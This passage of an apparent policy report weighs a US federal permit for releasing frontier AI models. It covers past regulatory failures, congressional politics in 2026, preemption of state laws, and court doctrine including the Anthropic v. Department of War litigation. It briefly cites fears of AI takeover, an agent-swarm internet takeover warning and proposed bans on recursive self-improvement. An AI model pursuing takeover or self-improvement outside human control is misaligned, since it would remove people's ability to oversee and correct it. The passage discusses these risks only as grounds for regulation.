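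Shoppers had little reason to object to the delay. The first GM crops resisted insects or tolerated weedkiller, which helped farmers and seed companies, while the food looked and cost much the same. *GM Foods and the Misperception of Risk Perception* (2004), by the social psychologist George Gaskell and colleagues, argues from a European survey that the lack of benefits mattered more than the perceived risks. Two British supermarket chains did offer shoppers a benefit in 1996, when they began selling a clearly labelled purée made from GM tomatoes at a lower price than the ordinary kind. It sold well at first, but sales fell as public alarm grew in 1998, and the shops dropped it the next year.

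The alarm over GM crops came partly from BSE, or mad cow disease. British ministers spent years assuring people that beef was safe, then announced in March 1996 that the disease had probably infected humans. The first large shipments of GM soya reached Europe that autumn. GM crops had nothing to do with BSE, but officials were again telling people that there was no evidence of harm.

In the United States, too, distrust of one technology is spreading to another. In *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Joe Borelli, a former Republican leader on the New York City Council, cites the government's record on pathogen research to argue for mandatory reporting of AI incidents, though he opposes stopping AI development.

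But BSE does not explain which countries blocked the crops. Britain, where the disease did the most harm, did not join the five governments, and Spanish farmers began growing GM maize in 1998. The economists Gregory Graff and David Zilberman suggested in 2004 that Europe's chemical companies had little reason to fight for approval because the new crops threatened to replace their pesticides. European farmers also stood to gain if the rules kept out American grain. Another explanation is the voting rules, which let a minority of governments prevent a decision and left the Commission to take the blame for overruling them. Campaign groups and supermarkets added pressure by making GM ingredients a commercial risk.

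The explanations can all be partly true, but they have different implications for AI. A regulator with a good record might have helped if distrust was the main cause, while better products were the answer if shoppers mostly saw no benefit. A permit would not address opposition from rivals who wanted to keep the product out.

The European Union tried better safeguards, setting up a new food safety authority and passing strict laws on labelling and tracing. Import approvals resumed, but GM farming did not spread. Since 2015 member countries have been able to ban the cultivation of a GM crop that the EU has approved, and more than half have done so. Europeans accept the technology most readily where they do not see it. Europe imports large amounts of GM soya for animal feed, and the resulting meat and milk need no GM label.

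The European GM food case fits the accident test best, although the accident happened in another industry. The approval law stayed in force, but companies could no longer get the decisions it provided for. Few Europeans missed GM food, whereas a government that stopped approving AI models would withhold updates to products people already use, so AI developers start from a stronger position.

### Expiry dates, executive discretion and missing consent

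| Rules | Legal basis | Expiry date | What happened | Test failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant standards | Statute | Yes | Lapsed in July 2023 | Quiet years |
| Gain-of-function policies | Funding conditions | No | Successive administrations replaced them | Change of government |
| GM crop approvals | EU directive | No | Approvals stopped from 1998 to 2004 | Accident, in another industry |
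| Select agents | Statute | No | In force since 2002 | None so far |
| Recombinant-DNA guidelines | Funding conditions | No | In force for nearly 50 years | None so far |

None of these failures looks like regulatory capture. Chemical companies defended their regulator, and seed companies could not get the approvals they wanted. Three cases are too few to show that capture is rare, but they show that a permit could fail politically even if its supporters prevented capture.

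The expiry date is the clearest cause. If the chemical law had been permanent, Paul would have needed a majority in both houses to repeal a programme that only one member of the House voted against. Executive discretion allowed the changes in pathogen policy, but the recombinant-DNA guidelines lasted under the same kind of discretion, so a president also needs a motive, which Covid-19 provided. A serious AI incident could provide a motive to change the informal American system of 2026.

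Lack of consent is the hardest of the three problems to fix. Congress can avoid the other two by putting a permit into statute with no expiry date. The European directive was also law with no expiry date, but it was weak because each approval required politicians to take responsibility for a product their voters did not want. An AI permit would face the same problem if an elected official had to sign every release. An agency could decide more routinely, at least until one of its approvals became a national controversy.

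### Whether a permit should have an end date

A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, can still be worth having. Legislators who would reject a permanent permit law may vote for a trial. The chemical programme began that way. A deadline should also make Congress revise rules that technology has overtaken, which matters more for AI than for physical security such as razor wire.

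A deadline does not guarantee a review, since Congress can renew a law without thinking about it or let it lapse without deciding to. Paul complained, with some justice, that Congress kept renewing the chemical programme without examining whether it worked, and that his committee had held no hearings on this renewal.

More frequent deadlines make a law more likely to lapse. If each renewal has a 90 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, a law that needs renewing every seven years, the limit in S. 2938, has an 81 per cent chance of lasting 20 years, because it needs two renewals before then. A law that needs renewing every two years needs nine, and its chance falls to 39 per cent.

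Renewal depends largely on who suffers if the deadline passes. When the authority for the FDA's user fees nears its end, drug companies face slower reviews and the agency faces losing staff, so both press Congress to act. Drug companies would still need approval for their drugs if the fees lapsed, whereas the duties under the chemical law expired, freeing companies from them without any effort on their part.

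Congress could copy the drug arrangement by making the AI permit permanent and putting an end date on something developers value, such as guaranteed deadlines for decisions or a cap on their liability. The Price-Anderson Act's cap on nuclear liability is a precedent. It began with a ten-year limit, and Congress has since extended it to 2065. When the authority lapsed in the early 2000s, existing reactors kept their cover and only new ones would have lacked it.

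A deadlocked Congress could leave developers needing permits from an agency that could no longer issue them promptly, much as European seed companies waited for votes that never came. Existing permits should therefore continue during a lapse. The compute thresholds and capability tests need regular revision, but not an expiry date. The select-agent law requires officials to review their list at least every two years, and they have added and removed pathogens while the duty to register stayed in force.

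## Congress, elections and lobbying in 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, so from January 2027 they will decide which AI bills get a hearing and a vote. President Trump stays in office until January 2029 and can veto whatever they pass. Until then, a permit law would need either his signature or many Republican votes to override his veto.

### The bills Democrats are preparing

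Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters story, describes planned bills on electricity costs, independent testing of advanced models and companies' liability for harm. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, named energy costs as a priority. Representative Lori Trahan plans to push for outside experts to check leading models against safety standards. Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator from Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency with power to police AI developers, which is closer to a permit system. As Reuters describes them, none of these plans would make a developer wait for approval.

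Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wants to race China but regulate frontier models like nuclear weapons and airplanes, according to *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026). Taken literally, the airplane comparison means a permit, since an airliner needs a certificate to carry passengers. A letter released three days later was less specific, calling for outside evaluation, protection against cyber and biological risks, and perhaps a ban on "Recursive Self-Improvement", in which AI systems build more capable AI systems on their own (Sen. Hickenlooper's office, 2026).

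Hickenlooper wrote to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the contenders for majority leader, asking them to consider a select committee on AI. Senator Ben Ray Luján had called for a bipartisan select committee in September (Keith, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, 2026). Senate Democrats were still debating how to set rules quickly when the Associated Press published *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026).

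The choice of committee affects who would write a permit law. Most select committees can hold hearings but cannot send bills to the floor, and Hickenlooper wants this one to complement the existing committees. *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026) sets out six principles for AI law from Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat. A new committee could slow a bill down if it competed with the Commerce Committee over it. But it could also help a permit survive, because its members and staff would keep asking about AI after the public had lost interest. The Senate's select committee on intelligence, which can also write bills, has overseen the spy agencies since 1976.

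### Sixty votes or sixty-seven

Hickenlooper's letter says Democrats could hold as many as 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so a united party would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member votes, that means 67 senators, including 11 Republicans, and 290 representatives. If Democrats held 230 House seats, they would need 60 Republicans there. Abolishing the filibuster would not help them pass a bill Trump opposed, because they would still need 67 Senate votes to override his veto.

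Democrats could instead attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass every year, as Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters. Congress has overridden Trump on such a bill before. He vetoed the annual defence bill in December 2020, partly because it left internet platforms' protection from lawsuits in place, and the House voted 322 to 87 and the Senate 81 to 13 to override him. It was the only override of his first term. But Republicans already supported that bill, and many might refuse to vote for one that contained an AI permit.

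Congress has not held a floor vote on a permit, so members' public positions are the best guide. Most of the positions in the table below come from Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) and Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). The last column is an inference.

| Member | Position in autumn 2026 | Likely response to a permit bill |
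|---|---|---|
| Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D) | Demanded a vote on their testing bill | Support, having proposed licences in 2023 |
| Cantwell (D) | Wants strong federal standards and independent testing | Support |
| Trahan (D) and Obernolte (R) | Promote the FRONTIER Act, which relies on private evaluators | Prefer something weaker, though Trahan calls their bill only a start |
| Thune (R), Senate leader | Was negotiating a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat | Dilute |
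| Cruz (R), Commerce chairman | Wanted a bipartisan bill from his committee | Dilute |
| Johnson (R), House speaker | Thinks companies can "self-regulate" | Block |

Johnson and Cruz lose control of the agenda in January, but Senate Republicans can still filibuster. The Senate talks had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*), and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. Democrats were divided between a group that wanted a compromise with Republicans and another that wanted sweeping rules, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). The second group may have little reason to accept a weak law in 2027 if it expects a Democratic president in 2029.

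### What Trump has said about AI controls

Trump made his clearest statements on AI on 14 September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI development. In posts on Truth Social, he called the idea of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity a "HOAX" and blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. He wrote that the "only control or 'guardrails' that AI needs" was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026), and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". The same day, he telephoned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, during an on-stage interview at a technology conference in Los Angeles and told the audience over the speaker that "the robots will not be taking over" (Basu, *I am the Hoax Buster*, 2026).

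Before the midterms, Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, according to Giella (2026) in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*. He was talking about Democratic legislation in general, and in these remarks he did not mention a permit or any particular AI bill. Giella suggests Trump might reconsider on AI because the issue has support in both parties.

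Trump also boasted in September that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. He seems comfortable with government control of AI as long as he exercises it. A permit law with published standards, deadlines and appeals would restrict the president as well as the companies. Hawley addresses this problem by praising the administration's informal testing and proposing to "put a little more process around it". Trump might be more willing to sign a bill that gave the president wide discretion, but a later president could use the same discretion to approve everything.

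A disaster could also change his mind, or persuade enough Republicans to override him. For this reason, Mills thinks the chance of legislation is "much higher than people anticipate." A permit passed after a disaster would start with broad support, though Congress would write it in a hurry.

### The bargain over state laws

Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, is the main thing Congress can offer AI companies in return for accepting a permit. California, New York and Illinois have each passed their own rules for frontier developers. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after President Trump warned them not to. A company that operates nationally has to follow all of these laws, so it has a reason to accept one federal law that replaces them.

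States fear that the federal law would be weaker than their own and that they could not add to it. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, said the June draft of the Great American AI Act "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". A ceiling would prevent California from demanding more than Congress does, even if the federal agency later stopped enforcing the rules.

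Supporters of state AI laws can block a federal bill that overrides them without putting much in their place, and the Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025 showed how little support that approach had. Companies and their Republican allies can block a strict federal law that leaves the state laws standing. A deadlock hurts the companies more because the states can keep legislating, and each new state law increases what the companies should be willing to concede for a single national rule.

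*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) collects reactions to the June draft that show how hard the exchange is to arrange. NetChoice, an industry group, objected that the audits could expose trade secrets. The Alliance for Secure AI liked the outside evaluators but wanted states to take the lead. The presidents of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union gave the draft a "hard no", and Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter".

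Sources disagreed about which state laws the draft would override. The *Examiner* reported that it would leave the Illinois bill alone, while the Future of Privacy Forum expected that bill to be among the measures most affected. Anthropic's leaked bill caused a similar argument in October. According to Stanciuc in *The Next Web*, it too would have overridden some state laws, and after criticism the company said the wording was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

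Congress could make the trade safer for the states by keeping their rules on catastrophic cyber and biological risks in force until the federal agency starts issuing permits, and restoring those rules if it stops. Companies that wanted relief from state laws would have a reason to lobby for the agency's budget. State laws on other matters, such as chatbots for children or fake images, would stay as they are.

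### Whether the leading companies want a permit

Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI all called for more government oversight in September. Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet. Altman wrote that no competitive pressure "should justify recklessness". Trump replied by asking when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

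Stigler's theory of regulation suggests that AI companies ask for regulation because they expect the rules to hurt their rivals more. That suspicion is reasonable, but the companies' recent conduct does not fit it well. Altman asked for licensing in 2023, yet OpenAI's 2026 blueprint would not let the government block a release, and Anthropic's bill would make officials go to court before blocking one. Companies that wanted a permit mainly to exclude competitors would probably have proposed one. OpenAI and Anthropic seem more interested in a national law with modest duties, which would make them more likely to weaken a permit requirement than to demand one. They could still use a permit to their advantage once they had one.

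Huang, who calls the risks overblown, has different interests. His company, Nvidia, sells chips to all the developers, so it gains when more of them train larger models.

Smaller developers would worry about the cost of compliance, and they now have some representation in Congress, where Representatives Russell Fry, a Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, are founding a caucus for small AI businesses. Exempting models below a compute threshold would protect most of these companies, but only until the threshold had to be lowered.

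Open-weight developers have a more serious objection. A developer cannot monitor users or switch off a dangerous ability after publishing a model's parameters, so a permit that required this would in effect ban open-weight models above the threshold. Hospitals could no longer run such a model on their own machines, and researchers could not examine it without a company's consent. A permit could instead require the developer to show that the model would be safe enough with its safeguards removed. That would allow many open models but not the most capable ones, so the dispute would continue. In one paragraph of his letter, Hickenlooper asks how to promote open-source innovation and calls for protection against cyber and biological risks, but he does not explain how to do both.

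### Liberty, resilience and China

In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that because a bill has to survive Trump's veto, Congress could end up with light rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. The best libertarian argument against a permit is that the agency issuing it would cause too much delay, a complaint patients once made about the FDA. That argument is weaker when a single mistake could cause an epidemic, and limiting the permit to cyber and biological dangers would at least keep the agency out of most other decisions.

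Civil-liberties campaigners have reason to worry about the safeguards. Checking users' identities and recording their questions would help catch attackers, but the government might demand the records of people's private questions. An administration could also use its power over permits to punish a company whose model gave answers it disliked. A law could reduce these dangers by limiting how long companies keep the records, requiring a warrant to search them and forbidding permit conditions about political content. Toh, at the Brennan Center, argues that safeguards should also cover uses hidden from the public, which suggests that some campaigners would want the rules to apply to the government. Exempting military and intelligence work might win Republican votes but lose those campaigners' support.

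Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan propose a different priority in their November 2026 essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*: societal resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They expect AI to be transformative but think the speed of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on the models' abilities. Building resilience could mean repairing software faster, screening DNA orders and preparing hospitals for outages, measures that help no matter which model an attacker uses.

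The argument for resilience weakens the case for relying on a permit alone, but the two approaches can work together, since staged access would give hospitals and water companies time to improve their defences. Resilience may also be easier to sustain politically, since nobody has to wait for a product. Its weakness is funding, because governments tend to cut spending on preparation when nothing has gone wrong recently.

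Opponents of a permit most often cite China. Johnson said that with a moratorium on AI development "we will lose our edge to China", and Trump claimed that President Xi had promised not to impede AI. China already requires many AI services to file with the authorities before launch, but that does not resolve the concern that a permit would cause delay.

Suppose an American developer finishes a model every four months and a regulator takes one month to review each one. If the developer can work on the next model during the review, every release comes a month late but the delay never grows. If it has to wait for approval before it starts the next training run, it finishes a model every five months, so after 20 months it has finished four models instead of five. Requiring permits for release would therefore slow American developers much less in a race than requiring them for each training run.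 Security conditions could even protect the American lead by making models harder to steal.

Some Democrats want to slow the AI race with China. Cantwell and 16 other senators urged Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on developing, testing and using frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. Altman also wants the government's help with international coordination. An agreement would remove much of the objection that permits would help China compete, but waiting for an agreement would give China's government a say in whether the United States required permits.

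### Election spending

AI money went mainly into super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest network, draws much of its money from an OpenAI executive and investors in the company. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival network, Public First, which favours stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) tracks the spending for The Intercept. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the figures from Federal Election Commission records.

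The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that, or 42 per cent, supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and lost the Democratic primary for a seat in Congress in June. By 26 October Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and reported $34 million in cash. It had also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules, so the filings do not fully show where the money went.

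Other totals are much higher. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation*, put spending by AI companies and their supporters in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Their figure probably includes donations from technology billionaires who had many other reasons to give.

Most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, including the groups' biggest bet of the general election, a candidate in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the result "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But many Republicans without AI money also lost, so measuring the money's effect would require comparing the backed candidates with others in similar districts. Only 5 per cent of the super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races, which suggests that the groups were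 mostly buying goodwill from likely winners.

Bores's defeat is equally hard to interpret, because both sides spent heavily. Bores said it had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", but other legislators may have concluded that writing an AI law can bring a multimillion-dollar campaign against them. That threat could influence a permit bill even if the advertisements changed few votes, and Leading the Future still had enough money to make the threat credible.

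The results are also weak evidence of a mandate for a permit. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told *Newsweek* that voters had sent "an overwhelming message rejecting Big Tech", citing his group's own poll. New senators such as Sherrod Brown in Ohio and James Talarico in Texas ran against giveaways to technology billionaires. Yet Schneier and Sanders, who want tougher rules, report an exit poll in which voters split on which party would better control AI. They also complain that Democrats have no compelling plan for AI.

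### Promises a company can withdraw

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to unilateral pauses. The decision is defensible, since a developer that stops alone loses customers and researchers to competitors while the danger from the competitors' models remains. The same reasoning supports a law, because a law could require all the leading American developers to stop under the same conditions.

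On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories can share a distrust of Anthropic without agreeing on a permit, and some accelerationists may have signed because they dislike the company's support for regulation.

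The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September has the same weakness as Anthropic's old promise, because a signatory could abandon it without a vote in Congress. California's SB 53 is slightly stricter, since a large developer that weakens its published safety framework must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. Under a permit, the developer would need the regulator's agreement before removing a required safeguard.

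## Whether the courts would uphold a permit

A developer that opposed a permit law would probably sue as soon as it took effect. Congress has the power to require permits for dangerous businesses, as it does with reactors and airliners, so the developer would need a narrower objection. It could argue that the permit restricts speech, that the agency has exceeded its powers, or that officials treated it unfairly.

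### Prior restraint and computer code

A prior restraint is a government order that stops people from publishing something before they publish it. American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to stop a film and prove that the law does not protect it. A permit puts the burden of proof on the developer instead. That burden makes a permit stronger than milder rules, but if publishing a model is speech and the permit is censorship, it is also the part courts are most likely to strike down.

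The closest precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued because he needed an export licence to publish the source code of an encryption program. In 1999 an appeals panel ruled two to one that the licensing rules were a prior restraint on speech, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants could not get a prompt ruling from a judge. The appeals court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The ruling therefore binds no court. Two other appeals courts later agreed that code can be speech, but one of them still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

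Courts have not settled whether a model's weights (its trained parameters) are speech. Researchers publish weights to share their results and let others study them, and courts already protect sheet music and source code, even though many people cannot read them. But no person wrote the numbers in the weights, hardly anyone learns anything by reading them, and most people download them to run the model. The DVD ruling suggests that weights would get some protection but that the government could still regulate what they do.

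It is equally unclear whether a model's answers count as speech. A company can argue that they do because it chose how its model responds, and users can claim a right to receive information. But in 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

### Two rules compared

Suppose Congress required a permit to publish the weights of any model that can break into a defended network. A court that saw this as regulating a hacking tool would apply intermediate scrutiny. The government would have to show that the rule serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary. A researcher challenging the rule could reply that it achieves little if anyone can download an equally capable foreign model. A court that saw the rule as censorship would probably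 strike it down, though in 1979 a judge stopped a magazine from printing an article on hydrogen bomb design. The government dropped that case after a newspaper published similar information.

A permit could instead let a company sell access to the same model only if it verified customers who wanted hacking tools, monitored use for attacks and protected the weights against theft. This rule would be much safer legally because it governs how a business runs a service. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. The Court assumed that the law affected speech but accepted the government's concern about Americans' data.

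Requiring the model to refuse questions about pathogens is harder to defend, because the condition singles out a subject. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to such rules, so the government must show that the rule serves a compelling purpose and that no less restrictive rule would achieve it. Preventing an epidemic is a compelling purpose, but a filter that also blocked a lot of ordinary biology could fail the second part of the test. Congress could limit the condition to detailed help with making a weapon, though an attacker might then piece together a plan from permitted answers. The cyber conditions therefore have a better chance in court than the biological ones.

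### Old statutes and new powers

Until 2024, courts usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. That year, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what the statute means. Under its major-questions doctrine, the Court also expects clear permission from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. In February 2026, the Court held 6–3 that a 1977 emergency-powers law did not let the president impose tariffs, although only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine.

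These rulings make export law a weak basis for controlling AI releases. In June 2026 the Commerce Department began treating remote use of a model as an export, and a judge would not have to accept that interpretation. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the department's decisions from ordinary court review, so a company would have to show that the department had violated the Constitution or gone clearly beyond the statute. Some justices also doubt that the major-questions doctrine applies to national security. The government might eventually lose such a case, but the controls could end before a court rules, since those on Anthropic lasted only 18 days.

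Judges who decide for themselves what an old law means can also read it broadly. In early 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of its model Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of the three judges on a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld his use of a 2018 procurement law to exclude Claude from the department's supply chain.

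That law covers people who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took "manipulate" to include skilful control without any bad motive. The dissenting judge thought Congress meant deceptive acts by hostile parties. Frazier (2026) similarly argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the court relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

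Congress could avoid most of these disputes by stating that nobody may release a covered model without a permit and expressly letting the agency set and revise the thresholds. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still give an agency this discretion, and the law on this point is fairly settled. The decision also protects the permit from later administrations, because a president who wanted to weaken the conditions by reinterpreting the statute could no longer count on judges to accept the new reading.

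### A regulator the president can fire

Congress used to protect regulators from presidents by giving commission members fixed terms and letting the president remove them early only for a good reason. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court held six to three that this protection was unconstitutional for the Federal Trade Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the decision overruled a 1935 precedent and probably applies to other commissions that issue binding rules, decide cases or sue private parties. An AI licensing agency would do all three.

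The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve because of its history. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that, in a separate case that day, the Court ruled that the administration had not given a Federal Reserve official a chance to contest her removal beforehand. A new AI agency would have no comparable history. It is also unclear whether a president could directly fire lower-ranking officials, such as a chief model tester appointed by the agency's head.

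Congress can still control how the agency makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members or more than a simple majority for decisions. Suppose an AI commission has five seats, three held by the president's party, and needs four votes to relax a safeguard. The president could fire the other two members, but the remaining three could not relax the safeguard until the Senate confirmed a replacement. The law would have to specify four votes, because a rule requiring four-fifths of the sitting members would let the three act alone.

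The same voting rule would be a mistake for ordinary permits. The commission could not approve any model with two seats empty, so a president could halt all approvals by firing two members. A simple majority should therefore be enough to issue or renew a permit under existing conditions, and staff should be able to suspend one in an emergency.

Another option is to separate testing from licensing. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* reports that Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Congress may establish independent agencies to help with its own work. A testing institute under Congress, like the GAO, could examine models and publish its findings, while an executive agency issued the permits. The president could still ignore the institute, but the public would know. The institute would need access to the models, and developers would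 deal with two bodies.

Even if a permit survived every court challenge, it could fail because an administration chose not to enforce it. After the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it and kept extending the delay for about a year while he arranged a sale.

### Notice, reasons and secret evidence

Due process requires the government to treat people fairly before taking away something they have a right to. For a permit, that would normally include giving the company notice of the problem, the evidence, a chance to answer, written reasons and an appeal. These requirements are well settled, and they are stronger for a permit holder than for a new applicant. Under existing law, an agency must usually give a licence holder written notice and a chance to fix the problem before suspending the licence, unless the holder acted wilfully or public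 safety requires faster action.

In an emergency, the government may act before giving the company a hearing. In 1979 the Supreme Court allowed New York to suspend a horse trainer's licence without a prior hearing after a horse failed a drug test, but faulted the state for not guaranteeing a prompt hearing afterwards. A regulator could similarly suspend a model that was helping an attacker, provided the developer got a hearing within days.

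Anthropic challenged Hegseth's decision in two courts because he had relied on two laws. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that earlier notice could have corrected a basic mistake (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). A four-page memorandum had warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation, but the company could not access a model once the department had installed it. The government later stopped relying on that claim. Lin held that without a real emergency, the department should have shared its unclassified evidence and let Anthropic reply in writing.

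Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit accepted notice given after the fact, considering any error harmless because Anthropic had since replied and failed to change Hegseth's mind. The court also gave less weight to the missing off switch, since Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. If other courts follow the reasoning on notice, a company that receives no warning may gain nothing by challenging that later. A permit law could provide a firmer remedy by making any suspension lapse after ten days unless the agency has disclosed its reasons.

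Classified evidence is harder to handle. A regulator may know from an intelligence source that attackers are using a model, or may want to keep a test secret so that developers cannot train their models to pass it. Judges can read such evidence privately, but the developer cannot correct errors in evidence it has not seen. The law could require an unclassified summary and let lawyers with security clearances see the rest. But the executive branch grants those clearances, and courts rarely interfere when it withdraws them. A judge would therefore need a list of cleared lawyers, and the agency could not be allowed to remove anyone from the list during a case.

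Appeals also have to be quick. Anthropic filed both lawsuits on 9 March 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The California court issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order protecting Anthropic, after 17 days. The D.C. Circuit refused to pause the exclusion, citing an active military conflict, and took 200 days to decide the case even on an expedited schedule. A ruling after 200 days would be almost useless to a developer that releases a new model every four months. The right to appeal would be much more useful if a judge had to decide within two weeks whether a permit suspension should continue during the case.

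### Retaliation and favouritism

The two courts agreed that the government may not use its powers to punish criticism, but they disagreed about what had happened to Anthropic.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | Officials punished Anthropic for its public criticism | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
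| Notice | The department had to give it beforehand | Notice afterwards was enough |
| Result | Set aside one designation and the wider ban on Anthropic | Upheld the other designation, two to one |

Judge Lin relied heavily on what officials had said and when. Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and the official who wrote the memorandum said in it that the risk had grown because of the company's hostility in the press. The day after the designation became final, the same official told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The D.C. Circuit agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but found that it had not caused the exclusion.

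The litigation is continuing. In April the government appealed the California injunction, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

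The government has more freedom when it chooses a supplier than when it regulates a business, so a company refused a permit out of spite should have a stronger claim than one refused a contract for the same reason. But an agency could still defend a vindictive refusal by pointing to a condition the company had rejected, as the Defense Department did. That defense would be easier to disprove if the agency had to publish its standards in advance and explain why it had treated a rival differently.

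The Center for American Progress wants its proposed safeguards against abuse, including a possible congressional override, to apply whenever an administration restricts a model, whatever law it uses. Otherwise officials could avoid the permit law's protections by returning to export controls. The think tank also fears that an administration could secretly demand changes to a model's political content in return for permission to release it. Publishing every permit condition, apart from sensitive technical details, would make such a demand much riskier.

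The congressional override is the weakest of these safeguards. Since 1983 the Supreme Court has barred Congress from cancelling executive decisions by a vote that the president cannot veto. An override would therefore usually have to survive a veto from the president who had restricted the model. Congress could instead make every emergency restriction expire after a fixed period unless extended by law, but a deadlocked Congress might then let a dangerous model back onto the market.

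### Design choices and their costs

| Design choice | Legal risk it reduces | Cost in speed or strength |
|---|---|---|
| State the permit requirement clearly in a new statute | A court finds that the agency lacks the power | Opponents can weaken the bill before it passes |
| Make the government go to court to stop a publication of weights | A court finds an unlawful prior restraint | Someone may publish a dangerous model before a judge rules |
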